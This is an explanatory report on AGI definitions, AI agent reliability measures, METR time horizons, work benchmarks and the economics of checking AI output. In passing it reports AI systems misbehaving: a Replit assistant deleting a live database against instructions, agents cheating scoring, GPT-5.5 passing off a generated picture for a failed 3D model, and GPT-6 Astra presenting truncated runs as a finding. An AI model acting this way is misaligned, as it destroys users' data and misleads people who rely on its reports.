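Falling prices can also produce sudden changes. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If a firm pays a person $500 to write a report, and an AI system can write it equally well for $8,000, the AI would cost $2,000 after one year, $500 after two and $125 after three. The firm would have no financial reason to use the AI for the first two years, but a year later it would save $375 on each report by switching. The system's abilities would not have changed, so a test for AGI would not predict the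 switch.

Across a whole economy, the change would probably be smoother. A task for which AI costs four times as much as a person today would reach the same price in one year, and one for which it costs 4,000 times as much would take about six. If tasks are spread widely across this range, firms will switch at different times and total use of AI will rise gradually. The rise would be abrupt only if many tasks became affordable together, for example because they all depended on one missing ability. Continual learning might be such an ability, since nearly every job requires it. Genewein and colleagues also warn that costs may fall more slowly, because more advanced systems may need much more computing and because companies may keep a lot of it for their own research. They don't predict how abrupt the effects will be, but they think that if AI progress keeps accelerating, which they say nobody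 can rule out, a series of transformative changes in different areas may be a better picture than a single step.

Feedback is a stronger reason to expect sudden effects. In ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling might take less time than the one before. If AI's overall research output took 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on, any number of doublings would fit into 24 months, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. Output would be 16 times its original level after 22.5 months, and more than 1,000 times its original level about six weeks later.

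Nothing can grow like this for long. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions usually slow such growth well before it runs away, which produces an S-shaped curve. Experiments still take time, and research may get harder as people and machines find the easier improvements. But nobody knows when these limits would slow AI research, and even a few doublings at an increasing rate could leave governments very little time to respond. Todd's milestone of automated AI research would therefore be a better warning sign than AGI. Even that might not have a recognisable date, because the curve has no break in it and each doubling arrives sooner than the last.

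## How reliable must the work be?

An accounts system that gets 95% of invoices right might be a useful assistant or a serious liability, depending on whether its mistakes are always on the same kind of invoice, whether it detects them, and whether each one costs £5 or £50,000. A definition of AGI that specifies only an average success rate omits all three factors.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

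Benchmarks usually measure average success, the share of tasks a system does correctly. Suppose two systems each get 90% of invoices right. System A fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on nothing else, while system B fails at random. An employer can send the foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to A. That wouldn't work with B, because nobody can predict which invoices it will get wrong.

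Consistency means succeeding every time the same task is repeated. A gets any domestic invoice right every time, but B has only a 59% chance of getting the same invoice right five times in a row.

A system can also be reliable in the sense that it signals when it is likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides this into calibration and discrimination. A calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. But a system that gets 80% of invoices right could report 80% confidence in every one and be perfectly calibrated, without showing which ones to check. Showing that requires discrimination, which means reporting lower confidence in the invoices it gets wrong. If a system makes mistakes on 50 of 1,000 invoices and flags 80 as doubtful, including 45 of the 50, a clerk who corrects the errors among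 the flagged invoices cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5%.

Finally, "reliable" can mean that mistakes do limited damage. Two hundred mistakes in 10,000 invoices cost £4,000 if each takes £20 to fix. A system whose only mistake is paying £50,000 to a fraudster has a far lower error rate but loses over twelve times as much. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare disaster. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

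### At least once, or every time

Two common measures of success over repeated tries have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success on one try | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
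|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Pass@k is the right measure when outputs are easy to check. If software can check a mathematical proof, you can generate five proofs and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant when every output takes effect, as when a system pays suppliers without anyone checking the payments.

Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If a system succeeds in four runs out of five, then six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, and the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% gives 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

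Over a set of tasks, pass^k also depends on how the failures are spread among them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%, its pass^5 34% and its pass@5 66%. A system with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^5 of only 3%. GPT-5 was therefore much more consistent than such a system, partly because it failed some of the same tasks every time.

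### How errors compound

If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% per step it is 82%. To have a 99% chance of finishing the task, the system would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that any mistake ruins the task, but some mistakes can be corrected. A clerk whose totals don't balance, for example, goes back and finds the wrong figure. If a system makes a mistake in 5% of steps but notices and repairs four-fifths of them, only 1% of steps end in a lasting mistake, and its chance of finishing correctly rises from 36% to 82%. Better checking can help as much as better work, but the system has to catch mistakes in time. If it sends money to the wrong bank account and notices only afterward, it may not be able to get the money back.

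Long tasks can also be harder than the arithmetic implies, because a step may become more difficult when it belongs to a longer job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this in four experiments with two open models. The models did the same first steps in a short version of an artificial task and in a long version with twice as many steps. In all four, the models were less accurate on those first steps in the long version. The main cause seemed to be the longer lists in its instructions. So a system that succeeds at a step 99% of the time in isolation may do worse when the same step comes at the start of a week's work.

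### How METR measures time horizons

Few people can say how many steps a job has, but they can time it. METR uses human working time as its measure of difficulty, in four stages:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
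2. The AI agent tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

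In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. Horizons have since grown so much that METR's tasks can barely measure them. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the suite had few very long tasks and the model could do most of the tasks. Since May, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

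METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success was harder to check. For example, METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

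The human timings are also uncertain. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would take, because its testers come to each task without the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs. Leaving out failed human attempts biases the estimates downward. ErnestScribbler (2026) took those failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

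A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

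### From half the time to nearly always

A 50% horizon isn't much use to an employer who needs work done correctly 99% of the time. The simplest way to convert one to the other is to assume that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Toby Ord proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

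P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/P). The horizon is about a third of h at 80% success and about 1/69 of h at 99%.

In Ord's model, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. That would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes, which makes GPT-5's ratio 5.5. The table starts from a 24-hour horizon and compares Ord's model with a METR curve that has GPT-5's ratio.

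| Success required | Constant failure rate | METR curve with GPT-5's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 5 minutes |

The last row is too unreliable to take literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could decide the result. If the marking is wrong on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent can't score 99%.

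Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", but shows that this doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Average success is 73% on one-hour tasks, so the first hour appears to carry a 27% risk of failure. The average is 37% on seven-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks, so the eighth hour appears to carry a risk of only about 5%. The apparent risk falls because the agent has failed nearly all the harder tasks by then, even though the failure rate within each task never changes.

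Repeated runs help to separate these explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, it would be four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the smaller gap implies that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's new conclusion. But the model assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's own experiments found otherwise. The failure rate within a task is therefore still unknown, and so is the best way to extrapolate to 99%.

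Horizons on real work may be much shorter than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's results from general benchmark scores. The extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes on Google's. Even when the same models were compared, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones.

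Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of 80%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. The 80% horizon also shrinks rapidly if a company's staff assign some tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall. In the constant-rate model, this reduces its 80% horizon from 7.7 hours to 2.1 without any change in ability. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. Naam's figures are still a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to office work, but they don't show that agents can manage only ten-minute jobs.

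### Has reliability kept pace with average ability?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as searching the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline's customers. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked each model how confident it was in its work.

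Over those two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The parts of reliability changed in different ways:

- **Consistency** stayed low. Models that could do a task often failed it on another run, and small models were frequently as consistent as large ones or more so.
- **Robustness** was uneven. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request.
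- **Awareness of errors** improved in one respect. Recent models' confidence matched their average accuracy better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.
- **Safety** improved markedly. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

However, this doesn't mean that the models still fail nearly as often as they used to. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that improved from succeeding on 10% of runs to 90% would score 0.64 both times, though its pass^5 would rise from almost zero to 59%. Outcomes also make up only a third of the consistency score. The rest depends on whether the model takes similar steps and uses similar resources each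 time, which may matter to an auditor but may not matter to an employer who only wants correct invoices.

METR's results are more encouraging. The length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) has grown about as fast as the length they can complete half the time (the 50% horizon). The 80% horizon is still much shorter, though. If the ratio between the two is the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon must double about two and a half times to reach today's 50% horizon. That would take about ten months if horizons double every four months, or fifteen if they double every six.

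Agents have become more reliable in that they complete more of their work, but they have improved less at doing the same thing every time and at recognising which of their answers are wrong. An unattended system needs both abilities. A person who reviews each result can compensate for a system that lacks them, but checking takes time.

### How reliable are people?

Under Legg's criterion of surprising failures, the standard is the human error rate on the same work, which isn't zero. Grégoire Mialon and colleagues reported in 2023 that people answered 92% of the questions in their GAIA benchmark correctly. Raymond Panko found that people in experiments typically make mistakes in 1% to 5% of the spreadsheet cells where they enter formulas. At a 2% error rate, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has only about a 13% chance of being free of errors.

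People's success also seems to fall more gradually with the length of a task. Zhao cites estimates by Hamilton (2026) that use a more flexible version of Ord's formula:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. If a person and an AI system each succeed at half of all eight-hour tasks, then under those estimates the person would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and the system at 82–90%. On 32-hour tasks, the person would succeed 31% of the time and the system 9–20%. So a system that matches people at one task length could be more reliable than they are on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. The human curve may partly reflect a mixture of strong and weak testers, though, so it doesn't show how one experienced employee would do.

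A raw error rate also leaves out the checks that catch a worker's mistakes. Offices can function despite those faulty formulas partly because errors come to light when a colleague reviews the spreadsheet, the accounts don't balance, or a supplier complains. A fair test would give the AI system the same checks as the clerk, or test both without them.

Even with equal error rates and equal checks, a workforce of identical AI systems would be riskier than a human one, because its members tend to make the same mistakes. According to Zhao, in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. Having a second copy check the first is therefore weaker protection than having one clerk check another. Suppose the limit above which invoices need approval drops from £5,000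 to £3,000. If one clerk in a hundred forgets the change, only her own invoices between the two limits go through unapproved, whereas if a hundred copies of a model share that mistake, all invoices in that range do.

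## Can current systems do an average worker's intellectual job?

By late 2026, AI systems could do many of the separate tasks in an office job at least as well as an experienced professional. There is much less evidence that any system could do the whole job without human help. Whether the separate tasks or the whole job matters more depends on the definition of AGI. The best-known definition based on work, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

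### What the charter leaves open

"Most" could refer to tasks, working hours or wages, and the charter doesn't say whether physical work counts. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, at least in limited settings, and those tasks take up 34% of working hours. Physical work as a whole would then take up about 45%. To cover half of the hours that count, an AI without a body would have to outperform people at about nine-tenths of non-physical work if physical work is included, but only half if it isn't. Measuring by wages would probably make the standard easier to meet, because the workers whose tasks robots can do tend to earn less.

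The charter doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have, or whether "outperform" refers to quality, speed or cost. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

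In some ways the charter is stricter than Legg's test of typical cognitive abilities. The system has to outperform people who are mostly trained for their work, and do so with little supervision. Legg's test wouldn't include preparing a company's tax return, because the typical adult can't do it. But the charter is looser in requiring only "most" economically valuable work. A system that outperformed accountants, lawyers and programmers could qualify even if it couldn't tell which of two cars in a photo was bigger, as long as few jobs depended on that ability. The same system would fail Legg's test. An average worker's job falls between these standards, since it takes training but not exceptional skill.

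### GDPval: about a day's work, judged blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on paid work from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards from the World Health Organization.

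Other professionals in the same occupation graded a model's work by comparing it with an expert's, without labels to show which was which. They typically spent more than an hour on each comparison. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some wins and losses depended on the grader's taste.

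In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of a 220-task subset. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). OpenAI has since released several more capable models, so today's best would probably do better. The average worker would presumably also lose to these experts fairly often.

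Read literally, a 60% win rate means a model already outperformed humans at most of this work. It doesn't show that the model was highly autonomous, because a person had decided what needed doing, gathered the files and written complete instructions. The subset also has only five tasks per occupation, far too few to show whether a model could do any particular job.

A win rate doesn't show how bad the failures are, either. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often rated it acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. If GPT-5.2 Pro's losses had the same mix, about one task in 130 would fail catastrophically. An office that did 50 such tasks a week would have one of these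 failures every two or three weeks.

Most employers would therefore want someone to check the work, and checking takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task, when a person reviews the model's attempt and redoes it if it isn't good enough, as

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time a person takes to review the result, H is the time an expert takes to do the task alone, and w is the share of the model's attempts that are good enough. On the graded tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate (w) of 39%, which gives a total of 360 minutes, 11% less than the expert working alone. If w rose to 74% and the times stayed the same, the total would be about 219 minutes. Even if the model were always right, the total would be about 114 minutes, so a person who checks everything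 this thoroughly can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as an expert working alone.

### The Remote Labor Index: complete freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole projects instead. They collected 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files and has to deliver the finished work. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version. The AI's work passes if most of them think that it meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it.

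The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were relatively cheap, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. Nearly half of all deliverables were poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about one in six had corrupted files.

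Scores have risen quickly since then. The July 2026 result in the table comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November result comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Best system tested | Projects completed to a client's standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
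| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure is about 99 of the 240 projects. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. Other leading models scored much lower, with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement came from better conditions. For each project in the first tests, agents had an hour, little of the relevant software and, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a $30 spending limit. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a spending limit of at least $50. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%. Most of the later rise probably came from better models, with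 some help from the reviewing agent.

These results depend on human graders. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on newer ones. The automated judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people passed it on 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and make realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this, and using 3D software is one of the things current AI does worst.

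### Why the two tests give such different results

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The biggest reason is probably that the two tests cover different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and usually produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Evaluators had to be able to judge the freelance projects by looking or listening, so these are mainly visual and audio work, which is harder for AI. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, for example, because their evaluation platform couldn't display it. For someone whose job is mostly emails, reports and spreadsheets, GDPval is the closer comparison.

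Whether a freelance project includes something AI can't do matters more than its length, because one such part is enough to make a client reject the whole project. The freelance projects do take about four times as long, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on the longer ones than on the shorter ones. METR assumes that AI does worse on longer tasks when it measures time horizons, which it bases mostly on software work. In the freelance projects, AI could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

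GDPval's grading isn't obviously more lenient. It counts a usable report as a loss if the report is slightly worse than the expert's, even though a client might have paid for it. But a win only means that the grader preferred the model's version, while a freelance project also has to be good enough to deliver to the client.

AI agents may also do worse when they have to work in messy surroundings. Brand and Burnham compare both tests with APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take experts only about two hours, but the agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files and other people's unfinished projects. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the 74% on GDPval. The comparison is rough because the APEX-Agents tasks were deliberately made hard for AI.

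None of these scores measures the share of jobs that AI can do. Dion Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, makes this point about the 41.3% figure in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Which tasks a test should include depends on its purpose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. Their own test concentrates on fields where the most advanced AI could have the largest impact, such as chip design, biology and trading. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but GDPval's approach is better for assessing whether AI can do an average worker's job.

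### Trying to automate a real workplace

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get AI agents to do his job, but they failed every task (*How close is AI to taking my job*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger attempt. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees.

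The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. AI did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. For example, when Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's style, with many examples to learn from, it crammed in so much that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer made a simple one.

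GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, which would have misled any reader who trusted the report.

After Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, Epoch AI repeated the test with six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

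Two things limit what this result shows. First, Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered understates what AI can do. Second, Epoch's staff are specialists who do unusually open-ended research, so a model that fails at their work might still handle more routine office work.

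Other evidence from real work is mixed. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, got early access to GPT-6 Astra, and its writers used it for every practical task they could think of. They judged it one of the first models to be a "fully capable" AI engineer. But Kan and colleagues, who tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, found it bad at software engineering even though they ranked it first overall. Agents inside OpenAI also did much better at checking training runs than at complex coding. Success rates for each kind of task are more useful to an employer than a general impression, because they show which work needs a person. But these rates still describe tasks within a job. Even the Epoch experiment didn't leave an AI in a job for months and count how often colleagues had to step in.

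### What a job requires beyond its tasks

Suppose an accounts clerk spends 30 hours a week on invoices, reports and spreadsheets, and 10 hours chasing suppliers, sorting out exceptions and finding out what her manager wants. An AI might do the first 30 hours perfectly, but a person would still have to do the other 10, plus about 8 hours of checking if the AI's work were checked as thoroughly as the GDPval graders did. The employer would need less than half as many clerks, but would still need some. To take over the job, AI would have to do the remaining 10 hours too, and do everything well enough that nobody has to check it.

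Much of what a worker needs to know isn't in the request. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how AI handles this by cutting their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. GPT-5 dates from 2025, but the cluttered chart shows a similar problem in late 2026. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style and still didn't pick up what they had in common. AI still struggles with missing information, at least when filling the gap takes judgement rather than looking up a fact.

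**Learning over months.** A new designer who made that chart would get it back with comments, and after a few months would rarely need them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't show whether AI improves in this way, because they test each task separately and give an agent at most a day to finish it. Legg considered continual learning a weakness at the end of 2025, and the results from late 2026 don't show whether it still is. For an employer, this may be the most important gap in the evidence.

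The main tests of paid work don't measure how well AI works with people. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client, and GDPval leaves out communication between people. High scores therefore don't show whether AI can persuade a supplier to resend an invoice or settle a disagreement between two departments. AI agents can coordinate with one another on some problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and Hinchcliffe puts the number of agents involved at about 1,000. But those agents all had the same goal, and software could tell each one whether its part was correct. Office work rarely has either advantage, so AI may still be weak at working with people.

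**Changing goals.** In every benchmark Brand and Burnham reviewed, the instructions stay the same from start to finish. Real clients change their minds, often after seeing a first draft. As of late 2026, AI seems good at adapting when someone spells out the change. When Mollick complained about the literature course he had asked Fable 5.2 to recreate, the model fixed each problem within minutes. It is less clear whether AI would notice that a goal no longer makes sense when nobody says so. If a customer goes bankrupt, for example, a good clerk stops preparing its quote without being told.

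**Responsibility for results.** Someone has to make sure the work is right, admit when it isn't and deal with the consequences. Current AI is poor at the first two. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically, so it added a second agent to review the work. GPT-5.5's substitute picture and GPT-6 Astra's false finding are similar failures. Both were harder to spot than a corrupted file because the result looked finished.

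Dealing with the consequences is only partly a matter of ability. A company can dismiss an accountant who signs false accounts, and a court can fine her, but neither can do much to a model. Employers might therefore keep a person in charge even if AI no longer made such mistakes. OpenAI expects people to keep this role, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that setting direction, making tradeoffs and bringing judgement and responsibility to the work will become more important for people as AI improves. That is hard to reconcile with the "highly autonomous systems" in its charter, unless the charter means systems that could work alone, whether or not anyone lets them.

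## What would minimal AGI change in the economy?

An employer who keeps a person responsible for an AI system's work has to pay for that person's time, so the system's value depends less on the price of each attempt than on how often someone has to check or redo the result. A minimal AGI would still make mistakes, as people do, and the cost of handling them would largely determine where it replaced workers and where it only helped them.

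### When checking stops paying

Suppose a person does a task for $100. An AI attempt costs $2 and checking it costs $20. If the check finds a failure, a person redoes the task for $100. When the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per task is

2 + 20 + 100(1 − p)

If nobody checks, the employer saves the $20, but each undetected error costs $1,000. The expected cost is then

2 + 1,000(1 − p)

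| AI success rate | Cost with checking | Cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $62 | $402 |
| 95% | $27 | $52 |
| 97.8% | $24 | $24 |
| 99% | $23 | $12 |
| 99.9% | $22 | $3 |

Checking is worth the money at 95% but not at 99%. If every task is still checked, going from 95% to 99% saves only $4 a task, and even a perfect system would cost $22 a task. Most of the saving comes from dropping the check, which brings the cost down to $12.

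When an employer should stop checking the system's work depends on how much an error costs. Checking is no longer worthwhile once the failure rate falls below the cost of a check divided by the difference between the cost of an error and the cost of redoing the task. In this example, that threshold is 20/900, or 2.2%. If an undetected error costs $10,000, the system has to be right 99.8% of the time before the employer should stop checking, but if it costs $300, 90% is enough. The same system might therefore write meeting notes unchecked but still need someone to approve its payments.

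The example assumes that checks catch every failure. If they caught only 80%, the cost at 95% success would be $36 instead of $27, which is still cheaper than not checking. It also assumes that people never make mistakes. A worker who makes an unnoticed $1,000 error in one of every fifty tasks really costs $120 a task.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this comparison. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking it falls much more slowly because checking takes human time. They think limited capacity to check work will hold back growth more than a shortage of intelligence will. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check in seconds.

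Their theory also explains why firms might stop checking too soon. If customers bear $700 of a $1,000 error, a system with 95% success costs the firm $17 a task without checks and $27 with them. The firm will drop the checks, even though the total cost, including customers' losses, is then $52 a task. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for those losses. They also warn that automating junior work removes the practice people need to become expert checkers. But they don't measure how fast checking costs are falling. Software tests and proof checkers already verify some work for almost nothing, so the cost of checking may limit some industries far more than others.

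### The part people still do

If AI frees up a share f of the time a job takes and a person still does the rest, the job speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − f)

If automated work takes almost no time, a job gets done twice as fast when 50% of it is automated, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Automating the final tenth can therefore add more speed than automating the first nine-tenths.

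This limit assumes that the AI's part takes no time, that the person's part can't be skipped and takes as long as before, and that nobody needs to check the AI's work. If checking that work takes a tenth of the time a person would have needed to do it, the job speeds up 5.3 times when AI does 90% of it and 9.2 times when AI does 99%. The job can't speed up more than tenfold, however much of it AI does.

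Faster work doesn't necessarily reduce employment. If translators become four times as productive, employers need only a quarter as many when demand stays the same, but just as many when lower prices lead customers to order four times as much translation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, assumes an outcome in between, where about half of the labour saved when AI helps a worker with a task goes into doing more of that task.

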